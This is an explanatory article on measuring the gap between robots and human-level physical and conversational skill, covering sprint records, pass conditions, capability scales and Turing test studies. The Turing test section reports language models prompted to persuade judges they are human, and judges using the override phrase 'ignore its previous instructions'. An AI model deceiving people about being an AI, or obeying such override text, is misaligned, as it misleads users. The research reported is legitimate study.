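# How to measure the gap between today's robots and human-level physical and conversational skill

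## What a human-level robot would have to match

A human-level robot would move, handle objects and converse as well as an ordinary person, and learn unfamiliar work about as fast. No robot in 2026 does all of this. Roboticists disagree about how far off such a robot is, partly because people seldom define "human-level" as a test a robot could pass or fail.

The results of August 2026 show the difficulty. On the 25th, in a semifinal at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds. Usain Bolt's human record, from 2009, is 9.58. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the robot hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. The record lasted a day. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot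 games close* (2026) gives 8.64 seconds for the final. The winner a year earlier had needed 21.50 seconds, according to 相 (2026), in *Autonomous athletes*. (Global Times puts the 2025 best at "over 12 seconds", probably a slip, since 12.86 seconds is the size of the improvement.)

Robots are still much worse than people at household work. The engineer Wai-keung Fung writes in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably take a family's washing from the basket to the folded pile. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that a leading company's robot succeeded in only about half its attempts at a set of chores, most of which would be trivial for an eight-year-old.

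The record 100-metre run was very probably autonomous, on a task that requires balance, speed and running in a straight line. Kommersant's *Китайский робот установил новый рекорд в беге на 100 м* (2026) reports that the 2026 rules made the sprint fully autonomous, so the robot had to recognise the track, keep its balance and calculate its movements alone, whereas the 2025 rules had allowed remote control. In Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint*, the developer likewise says that the robot now uses map-based positioning and no longer depends on the lane markings. However, a summary of the rules in Global Times' *The 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to start in Beijing in August* exempts "the 100 meters and 400 meters hurdles" from the autonomy requirement, which could include the flat 100 metres or cover only the two obstacle races.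 The second reading is more likely, because Qianlong's *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026) reports that every robot in the 400-metre obstacle final ran under remote control.

### Why running is easier than folding a shirt

Running at that speed is hard to engineer. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that balance, control, impacts and mechanical strength all become much more challenging as a two-legged machine speeds up. But the task is the same on every run, because the track is flat and the finish line doesn't move.

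Dancing has the same advantage. In February 2026, robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed spins and backflips at a televised gala without an operator. Robot makers have to predict how the world will respond to each movement, which is easier in a dance because "the floor doesn't do anything," as Brian Machado of the startup Bracket Bot told Understanding AI. Engineers can simulate a hard floor well enough for a robot's software to run through a gait millions of times before it is used on a real robot.

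A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a hand closes on them, and lifting one corner of a T-shirt changes the shape of the rest. The shirt may be inside out, or one sleeve may lie under another garment, so the robot can't replay a stored movement. It has to detect when the cloth slips and correct its grip. Soft materials are also much harder to simulate than floors, so practice in simulation helps less. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, calls manipulation (the handling of objects) the core unsolved problem of robotics and attributes more than 90% of the value to it. His company works on manipulation, so the percentage calls for some caution, but the view that it is the core problem is common among roboticists.

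A race also measures very little of what a working robot needs. Tiangong Ultra won without being able to stop. After the fall, Hong asked whether robots can halt safely, recognise unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on working, and a race time measures none of these abilities. The robot also doesn't have to run as people do. Sport scientists quoted in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) say that it did not beat Bolt by running like him or any other human. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* lists four human records beaten at the Games, all in athletics (the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres, and the high jump).

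In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined sensing and moving over such an immense span of time that people do not notice the effort involved. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it impressive because they still do it badly.

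Moravec's paradox describes which skills take the most effort to build, and it doesn't predict when the gap will close. The sprint has already weakened it, because mobility was half of Moravec's example and is no longer so hard for robots on a flat track. The part about perception has held up better, especially where perception has to guide a hand.

Human intuition is a poor guide to robots' abilities because people rate a feat by how hard it would be for them. Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter Understanding AI that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". He said robots can perform acrobatics that very few humans could manage, yet picking up a can of Coke turns out to be very difficult. People can also underrate progress on tasks they find easy. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins,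 whom the newsletter also cites, see a real breakthrough in recent work, and folding a shirt, which seemed basically impossible for a robot five years ago, is now routine in demonstrations. A video of a robot folding a shirt may show a more important result than one of a robot doing acrobatics.

### How current robots work

A *policy* is the program, usually a trained neural network, that controls a modern robot's movements. It takes in camera images, joint angles and sometimes readings from touch sensors, and outputs commands for the motors. It does this many times a second, so each new command can be based partly on the effect of the last one.

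For running and dancing, engineers commonly train the policy by trial and error in simulation, with a score that rises when the simulated robot moves fast or stays upright. For handling objects, they rely on demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot remotely (*teleoperation*) while a computer records the sensor readings and the operator's actions at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar readings. To get a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence trained on 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. Errors are known to compound with this method, because a small error can put the sock in a position that no demonstration contained, which makes the network's next movement less reliable.

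One trick with a sock took eight hours, and developers want to avoid repeating that for every chore. Their main hope is the *robot foundation model*, a policy trained on broad data first and then adapted to particular tasks. Text from the internet contains no motor commands, so laboratories pool their robot recordings for training. One such project, Open X-Embodiment, has gathered more than a million movement sequences from 22 types of robot.

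Pooling has limits because physical skill depends on the body that performs it. Fung's example in Robohub is a laundry machine with rigid arms, overhead cameras and grippers made for fabric. A humanoid that copied its movements might fall over, because it has to shift its hips and feet to stay upright when it reaches across a table. The humanoid could use the laundry machine's knowledge of what a shirt and a good fold look like, but it would still need its own way of producing the fold.

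A robot is *autonomous* when it acts without a person steering or stepping in during the task. National Law Review's *2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) uses a similar definition: once the event starts, no human directs the robot's actions in real time. A robot trained by teleoperation still counts as autonomous if nobody controls it during the test. Audiences often can't tell when a robot is being teleoperated. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, and Understanding AI considers it "pretty clear" that people were controlling them remotely. If so, the hardware was good enough to tend a bar, but the software was not. In the Beijing games' contests based on real workplaces and homes, the organisers gave completing a task autonomously a weight of 1 and completing it by teleoperation a weight of 0.5.

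*Transfer* is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Many older demonstrations showed almost no transfer, and a change in the lighting could make them fail. In March 2026, several roboticists named a demonstration by the startup Generalist as the most impressive they had seen at an Nvidia conference. Two robotic arms took a phone out of its box and put it back. The roboticists were struck that the company said it had prepared for only a few days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, regards transfer to a new background as basically solved, at least for his own company, but other kinds of transfer as still difficult. He gives the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then handed a backpack with buckles. Understanding AI finds it unclear whether current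 robots would cope.

Most people would cope with the buckles without noticing that anything had changed, so any comparison with them depends heavily on how well a robot's skills transfer to new conditions. A robot that has practised one task in one room can score highly there, but that score gives almost no information about how it would perform in another room.

### Conversation, learning and physical skill

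Three abilities need to be measured separately. Conversation is the ability to talk with people as a person does. Learning is the ability to take on a new task, measured by how many demonstrations and how much practice and data the robot needs. Physical skill is how well the robot performs tasks with its body once it has learned them.

Fluent conversation does not show that a robot is good with its hands, though it can make the robot seem capable in general. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, already converse fluently, and a manufacturer can connect one to a robot's microphone and speaker without improving the robot's hands. A language model trains on text, and even a perfect written description of how to tie a shoelace leaves out the forces at the fingertips and the timing of the corrections.

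Many robot foundation models start from a network that developers have already trained on text and pictures from the web. Google DeepMind tested this approach in 2023 with a system called RT-2. The web training made the robot better at recognising unfamiliar objects and at following instructions about them, but its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data. Web training can help a robot work out which mug somebody wants, for example, but the robot has to learn how to grip the mug from another source.

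Planning falls between the two, and experts are less sure about it. Many human jobs last for hours, such as rebuilding an engine or assembling kitchen cabinets, while the most impressive robot demonstrations cover work that takes a person a few minutes. Gervet thinks a robotics company should build skills of five to ten minutes, and he expects the general-purpose AI companies to supply the long-range planning. If he is right, progress in language models would help robots considerably once the short skills exist. Understanding AI questions whether the work can be divided this way, since people often discover something halfway through a subtask that changes the whole plan. This objection seems sound for repairs and cooking, but weaker for moving boxes.

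A robot's skill at a task can also differ widely from its ability to learn new ones. A robot can be excellent at the one task its makers spent months on and need months more for the next. Another might copy a new task from a single demonstration but perform it slowly and clumsily. An employer choosing between them would want to know how well each robot performs and how quickly it learns.

Physical skill itself consists of abilities that vary separately. Tiangong Ultra's developer built it for track events, and its sprint times don't measure how well it can use its hands. Endurance is another such ability. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool, according to Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Warehouse workers are expected to go longer between breaks.

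### From Turing's game to the whole body

The idea of replacing an argument about machines with a test goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?", but Turing soon dropped it because answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions simply followed common usage, the answer would come from something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He instead proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

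Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. The date was too early, but language models have since passed some versions of the test.

Turing deliberately left the body out of his test. Using typed messages draws a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw no reason to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. By that reasoning, neither running the 100 metres in Beijing nor doing the laundry is relevant to his test. He did take learning seriously, though, and towards the end of the paper he suggested building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

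In *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989) and *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test, which adds physical abilities to Turing's typed conversation. A machine passes only if it can do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people can't distinguish from the way real people do it. One of his reasons was that we judge other people's minds by how they find, use and react to things, as well as by what they write. Another was that the words in a purely symbolic system get their meaning from the humans who read them, unless something connects the words to the things they stand for. Senses and movement could provide that connection. Harnad also suspected that a machine might need these physical abilities even to pass Turing's typed test, but language models have made this less plausible, at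 least for short conversations.

Harnad's test is the most complete of the early definitions of "human-level" for a robot, but it is nearly useless for measurement because it gives only a pass or a fail. A robot that can do nothing and a robot that can do everything except peel an orange both fail, so the test can't show how much of the gap remains. It also requires the robot to perform in a human manner, as well as achieve human results. Tiangong Ultra runs faster than Bolt but moves nothing like him, so under Harnad's wording its run would not count as human performance, though a warehouse manager would readily count it.

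## Turning the question into pass conditions

A *pass condition* is a written statement of what a machine must do to pass a test, and under what limits. Harnad's test has one, but nobody could finish running the test because the list of things people can do is endless. A usable condition must specify what claim is being tested, which people the robot must match, and whether one machine must do everything. It must also specify how much help, time and error the robot is allowed, whether a single success is enough, and who judges. Robot makers and forecasters often leave several of these choices open, and any one of them can change a pass into a fail.

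### The choices and how they move the answer

"Human-level" can describe a part of a robot as well as the whole. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) defines it for actuation, the force and movement that motors deliver at the joints. To meet the definition, a robot must deliver the torque and power that humans produce, in the same postures and at the same speeds, across representative tasks. It must also have adequate reach, responsiveness, efficiency and resistance to overheating. Because the definition covers only actuation, a robot could meet it and still be unable to fold a shirt.

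A forecast can't be proved wrong unless it defines what it predicts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the prediction "AGI 2027", which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026 without defining artificial general intelligence. Lee contrasts it with a forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in which AGI must outperform a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date is 2050. Because the definition leaves out physical work, the forecast could come true while robots still struggle with tasks such as laundry.

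The *human reference group* is the set of people the robot has to match. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%, while the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. A machine that scored 60% would be far above or far below human level, depending on which group it had to match. For folding laundry, the reference group could be untrained adults or hotel laundry staff. A robot as good as the untrained adults would probably be good enough for a household but not for a hotel.

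If several machines may share the work, a sprinting robot, a shirt-folding robot and a chatbot together already look impressive. The test must also define what counts as part of the system. *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (Jordan, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) defines a humanoid robotic system as the robot plus anything else it needs for the job, which can include external sensors, outside computers, workplace fixtures and even teleoperation. That definition suits a factory that only needs boxes moved, but it would invalidate a comparison with people, because the operator could be supplying the skill.

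Limits on time and error can reverse a result without any change to the robot's hardware. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With modified software, it succeeded in all ten, with a median time of four minutes. The modified version would get a perfect score on a test with no time limit, but both versions would probably fail with a one-minute limit, which is generous for a person. Errors also differ in severity. In a simulated test by the firm Artificial Analysis, seven of nine AI models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile, and a plain success rate would count this the same as any other failed attempt.

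One success is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts and its makers try 50 times. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and a video of a success could look just like one of a robot that never fails. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* says that making a robot that can do a task once is much easier than making one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. Even at 99% reliability, a robot that repeats a task 300 times a day will fail about three times.

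The choice of judge matters for the same reason. A developer knows how many attempts came before the one in the video and has a financial interest in how the video looks. An outside judge who chooses the objects and sees every attempt is harder to mislead.

### The Metaculus question, clause by clause

The best-known attempt to combine talking and handling objects in one pass condition comes from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has drawn forecasts from about 1,900 people. The criteria, as reproduced in a copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, require "a single unified software system" that can meet four conditions, "all completable by at least some humans".

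This reference group applies to each condition separately, which makes the standard higher than it sounds. Very few people, if any, could meet all four conditions, so the system has to match the combined abilities of several specialists.

The conversation clause requires the system to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. Participants can send text, images and audio files, as they would in a messaging app. This covers much more than Turing's typed game, but not live speech, which a household robot would need. The system must pass "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough if the site's administrators think the test was well designed. The criteria don't specify how many judges there must be or what share of them the machine must fool.

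The robot clause requires a system with suitable actuators and human-readable instructions to autonomously and "satisfactorily" assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent. The task is a sensible choice because a model kit demands fine handling, a long sequence of steps and the ability to turn written instructions into movements. But the clause sets no limit on time or failed attempts, and it doesn't specify whether developers may train on the same kit beforehand. A single demonstration satisfies it, so a laboratory could spend two years on this one car, fail 200 times and pass on the next attempt.

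The knowledge clause requires a score of at least 75% in every subject on the Hendrycks test and 90% on average. That average is just above the researchers' estimate for experts, so matching it would take dozens of specialists, each answering in their own field. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a system that knows virology well may have to reproduce some wrong answers to reach the 75% minimum.

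The programming clause is the most precise of the four. The system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, and only its first answer to each problem counts. If the question's author had written the robot clause the same way, it would specify a number of kits, a success rate and one attempt at each kit. Leading language models can probably meet, or nearly meet, the knowledge and programming clauses by now. If so, the date depends mainly on the conversation and robot clauses.

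The question resolves as soon as one of three things happens. Someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decides by majority vote, or the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet the criteria. The last route is the weakest part of the question, because the developers have the most to gain from a yes and could settle it without publicly showing their system build the car.

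On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median was October 2032 in July 2026 and July 2032 in August 2025. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after the release of GPT-4, gives October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. The large shift therefore came in about a year, around the time language models became famous, and the median has moved only a little since. Metaculus also has a "weakly general" question, whose conditions include school mathematics and a video game but no robot. Its median was January 2026 when The Decoder's article was written. No such system had appeared by the end of that month, and the median is now September 2027.

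The Metaculus definition has a median date about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's, even though it includes a robot and the panel's leaves out physical work. Part of the difference must come from having different forecasters, but the wording probably explains much of it. Building one model car once, with any amount of preparation, is much easier than beating top experts at 90% of their work at a limited cost.

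### Does one unified system make the list general?

A common objection to the question is that a system could pass a list of narrow tasks without having general ability. A laboratory could train a system specifically to assemble one kit, answer multiple-choice questions and solve programming exercises, perhaps for the publicity, and that system might be useless at anything else.

Defenders reply that the criteria require one system to do everything, not a collection of specialised parts. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a quiz question or name the pieces while it assembles the car. In their view, a single system that could do such different tasks could also do many others.

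The reply works for conversation. Judges who have two hours and want to expose a machine can ask about anything or invent a puzzle on the spot, so preparing a system for a fixed list of questions is not enough. A system that passes must be general at least in language, and the unity requirement means the same system must also build the car.

For physical skill, the reply is much weaker. The criteria allow developers to train a single neural network on exactly the listed tasks. Such a network has no separate parts to object to, and it could report its progress while it worked, but it might fail with a different kit. General ability in language doesn't solve this problem either. In the Artificial Analysis test, published in November 2026, nine general-purpose language models each wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree G1, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The best, GPT-6.2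 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and played a toy piano, and all nine got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack in total. These were simulations, and the models were not built for robotics, but the results show that one system can write programs and cross a room without being able to grasp most of the objects in it.

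On balance, the objection is right about the robot clause and wrong about the question as a whole. A small change would repair most of the damage: the judges could pick the kit on the day, from a range that the developers had never seen. (For what it's worth, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stands at 76% for yes, but only seven people have traded on it.)

### Coffee, a degree and a job

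Older proposals tried to test generality through everyday life instead of a list of tasks. In a 2007 interview with *PC World*, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Others turned his remark into a test in which the robot has to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press.

The coffee test is a better test of physical skill than the Ferrari kit because the kitchen must be unfamiliar. Kitchens differ, while the kit contains the same parts every time, so the robot has to transfer its skills to make coffee at all. But the coffee test's other conditions are as loose as the Ferrari test's. It has no time limit and no rule about asking the owner where the filters are, and one success in a tidy kitchen with a capsule machine would arguably meet it. Testing the robot in twenty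 kitchens chosen by someone else would make it much stronger.

In *New Scientist* in 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a test in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as people and passes by graduating. The test covers learning over several years, and universities already have examiners who don't work for robot companies. How much physical skill it requires depends almost entirely on the course. A language model could complete much of an online philosophy degree without a body, while a dentistry degree would require better hands than any robot has.

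In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an employment test, which machines pass when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test compares machines with workers in each trade and requires acceptable performance, which employers already have to judge. Nilsson also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, so the test gives a score long before machines pass it.

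That number can rise without any robot becoming more like a person, because special-purpose machines can take over one job at a time, often after an employer has rearranged the workplace to suit them. Nilsson saw this and argued for building general systems that could learn many jobs instead. A version of his test for robots would have to require explicitly that the same robot be trained for each new job, much as a new employee would be, and work in a workplace laid out for people.

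### Graded scales

Scales with several levels solve the problem with Harnad's test because they can measure a robot's progress before it is complete. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators compare machines with people on nine scales, each with five levels, where level 5 is at or near full human ability. Three of the scales are most relevant to robots and conversation.

| OECD scale | Current level | Typical task at that level | Typical task at level 5 |
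|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Scoring essays | Describing video automatically |
| Manipulation | 2 | Moving toy blocks from a table to a container | Helping a person to dress |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carrying supplies around a hospital | Assisting a disabled person at home |

The ratings fit the general picture that machines talk better than they handle objects, but these ratings are provisional and rest on evidence from 2025 or earlier. The language rating is probably too low by now, because it was based on models for which weak reasoning was a main limit, and language models have improved greatly since. The manipulation rating is harder to update because a robot can have features of two levels. Level 2 robots struggle with elastic and slippery materials, while level 4 robots can handle non-rigid objects. A robot that folds shirts well at a fixed table but fails when somebody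 moves the table has features of both.

This happens because each level combines several things, such as clutter, materials, precision and time pressure, and a robot can be ahead on one and behind on another. The OECD's review found no benchmark that comprehensively covers manipulation at the top levels, 4 and 5, so anyone who claimed that a robot had reached human level on this scale would be relying on judgement rather than an agreed set of tasks.

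Jordan and colleagues avoid some of the bundling. Their model, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA published in March 2026, splits a humanoid's abilities into 18 capabilities, such as sensing force, planning a grasp and adapting to uneven ground. Each has five levels, from 0 (absent or completely rigid) to 4 (comparable to a human or better, even in unknown and changing conditions). They then work out the minimum levels each job requires. Their results for four industrial jobs, grouped into four domains, are as follows.

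| Job | Mobility | Manipulation | Cognition | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading and unloading trucks | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Picking orders in a warehouse | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tending a machine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Basic maintenance | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Truck unloading, which employers usually class as unskilled work, requires human-level ability in three of the four domains. Boxes shift during transport, some are wet or crushed, the floor may be uneven, and people work nearby. Machine tending requires much less because the parts and movements stay the same, so an employer could get useful work from a robot that is far below human level.

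The figure for each domain is the highest level the job requires in any capability within that domain. If a job needs level 4 in one kind of manipulation and level 1 in the rest, the table shows a 4. This is prudent, since one missing skill can stop the whole job, but it can make a job look harder than it is. It is safer to compare the robot with the job on each capability separately.

The researchers also applied their model to a real robot, the G1. According to Fraunhofer IPA's *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (2026), the robot has progressed considerably in areas such as mobility but still needs significant development to meet industrial requirements. Jordan and colleagues say that it comes with controllers for walking and balance and a few basic arm movements. Buyers have to program almost everything useful themselves.

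Other scales compete for the same role. Spider's Web's *Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5* (2026) reports that the chip designer Arm has proposed six levels, from RL0, where a robot only reacts by fixed rules, to RL5, where it improves its own strategies. More than 80 companies have joined the initiative, including Unitree, so the scale would grade robots made by many of the firms behind it. *A Survey* (2025) describes a scale that grades robots on autonomy, task difficulty, environment and social understanding. A level on one scale doesn't correspond to the same level on another. Under Arm's proposal, a factory robot that is faster and more precise than any person can still be rated RL0, because the scale measures how a robot adapts, not how well it performs.

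Levels also don't measure distance. A robot at level 2 of 5 isn't necessarily 40% of the way to human ability, because the steps may not be equal, and the last could take longer than all the others together. Jordan and colleagues warn that their levels mark qualitative shifts and are not a linear measure of performance. Scales are useful for finding which ability is holding a robot back, but a claim that a robot has reached a level still needs a pass condition for that level.

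### Rewriting "robots can do housework"

The claim that robots can do housework has some support when it is left vague. The Standard's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* reports that Figure AI's latest humanoid can tidy and clean a living room by itself. The same article says that when 1X launched Neo, which it billed as the first humanoid ready for consumers, a person off to the side was steering it. Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense told the newspaper that most humanoids on show either have a remote operator or follow very specific paths and chores. A full pass condition would separate these cases, and could read as follows.

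> One model of robot, with the same software throughout, works in 20 ordinary homes that its developers have never seen. In each home it receives written instructions for three chores: wash, dry and fold a basket of mixed laundry, load and later empty the dishwasher, and clear the table after a meal for four. Twenty adults with no training in domestic work, one per home, do the same chores from the same instructions. Nobody steers, resets or helps the robot, but it may ask the householder any question that the adults may ask. A chore counts as complete if the result meets a written checklist and nothing is broken. The robot may take up to twice as long as the adult did in that home, not counting the time the appliances run. It passes if it completes at least as many of the 60 chores as the adults do and injures nobody. An independent laboratory chooses the homes, scores every attempt and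 publishes all the results.

The threshold is the adults' own score because people also break plates and misread instructions, and might not reach a fixed 95% either. The numbers are matters of judgement. A buyer who is out all day may not care if the robot takes five times as long as a person, and could relax the time limit without changing the other conditions. Other changes, such as allowing remote control or letting the developers train in the test homes, would alter the claim being tested.

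No robot in 2026 is likely to pass. The leading company's robot that completed only about half of its simple chores would fail on success rate, regardless of its speed. A narrower claim, that a two-armed robot at a fixed table can fold T-shirts from a pile, needs a much shorter condition, and some current robots might well meet it.

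## Testing conversation

Researchers run the Turing test in two main forms. In the two-party form, a judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In the three-party form, which is closer to Turing's own game, the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and picks which one is the person. Both forms give the percentage of the time the machine passed as human, but the percentages mean different things.

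In a three-party test, a judge who can't tell the machine from the person will pick the machine as the human half the time. A rate of 50% therefore means that the machine was as convincing as the people it competed against. A two-party test has no such threshold, because a judge may be suspicious enough to call everyone a machine or trusting enough to call everyone human. Its results are meaningful only when compared with how often real people are judged human in the same test.

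In the online game Human or Not, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a stranger or a bot. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that players were right in 60% of the games against bots, so the bots passed as human about 40% of the time. That is about 10 points below 50%, but 33 points below the rate for people, whom players recognised as human 73% of the time, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). In that paper's own two-party experiment, GPT-4 with its best instructions passed in 50% of games, which means judges identified it no better than chance, but people passed in 66%.

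*Who are you?* points out that Turing's 70% figure was a prediction. It was not a threshold for passing either form of the test, so a machine that fools 30% of judges hasn't passed.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In three-party tests of older language models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen reported the first clear pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side and had five minutes to decide which one was with a person. The median chat had eight messages, roughly four from each side.

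The machines were two large language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, and two weaker systems for comparison, GPT-4o and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which follows hand-written rules. The three language models received a short prompt (written instructions) telling them to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and details of the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows how often judges picked each system over the real person.

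| System | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
| LLaMa with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
| LLaMa without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

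ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they had all been guessing, every system would have scored about 50%, which would have looked like a pass. Judges picked ELIZA as the human in only 23% of games, so most of them were paying attention. That is still a high rate for a program from the 1960s. Some judges chose it because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games overall, so judges found it more convincing than the real people. This is a stronger result than a pass, but it also means that the machine was distinguishable from people, since a judge who knew about the bias could have reversed every guess and been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen measured how well a machine fits people's expectations of a human, which a real human may fit less well.

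### Longer tests and other languages

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a version with 15-minute games. They recruited 205 people from Prolific and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%) and LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), so both still passed, while ELIZA fell to 16 of 95 (17%). The extra time may have helped the judges a little, since LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games against the same kind of participants, but that drop is small enough to be chance.

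*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a longer test, held in Finland and in Finnish. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Over 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model passed under the rule the researchers had registered in advance. The games tested the model less thoroughly than their length suggests, because the typical judge asked only five questions.

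*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a group version of the Turing test in which 17 people and 19 language models were all both judges and suspects. The people also sometimes mistook models for humans in this version, but the test was too small to show how often this would happen in general.

### What decides the result

The persona prompt made the largest difference in the 2025 experiment, where it raised GPT-4.5's overall rate from 36% to 73%. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions and an unprompted model would admit to being an AI. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models *can* pass. But a household robot will have whatever personality its manufacturer gave it, so the result for a model with a carefully chosen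 persona may not apply. In Finland, the researchers reduced their influence by giving the model a description of the game and letting it write its own prompt. Other teams can easily copy this method.

Judges also vary in skill, and many use poor methods. In the 2025 experiment, 61% of games included small talk, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate judges typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Few people did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. In Finland, half the judges began by looking at style, such as slang and missing commas, but when judges decided on style, they were wrong more often than right. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better.

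None of the judges in the 2025 experiment were recruited for their expertise. Their self-reported knowledge of language models made no consistent difference to their accuracy, but that knowledge isn't the same as years of work on how models fail. The students got course credit and the Prolific workers got paid, and Jones and Bergen suggest that higher stakes might make people more discerning. A test designed to expose the machine should pay judges for correct verdicts and let them practise with feedback first.

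The score depends as much on the human witnesses as on the machine, because a bored person who types "idk" to every question makes the machine seem more human by comparison. Witnesses need a reason to convince the judge and instructions on how to do it. In the 2025 experiment, only the model had a carefully tested persona. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

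### How many conversations a test needs

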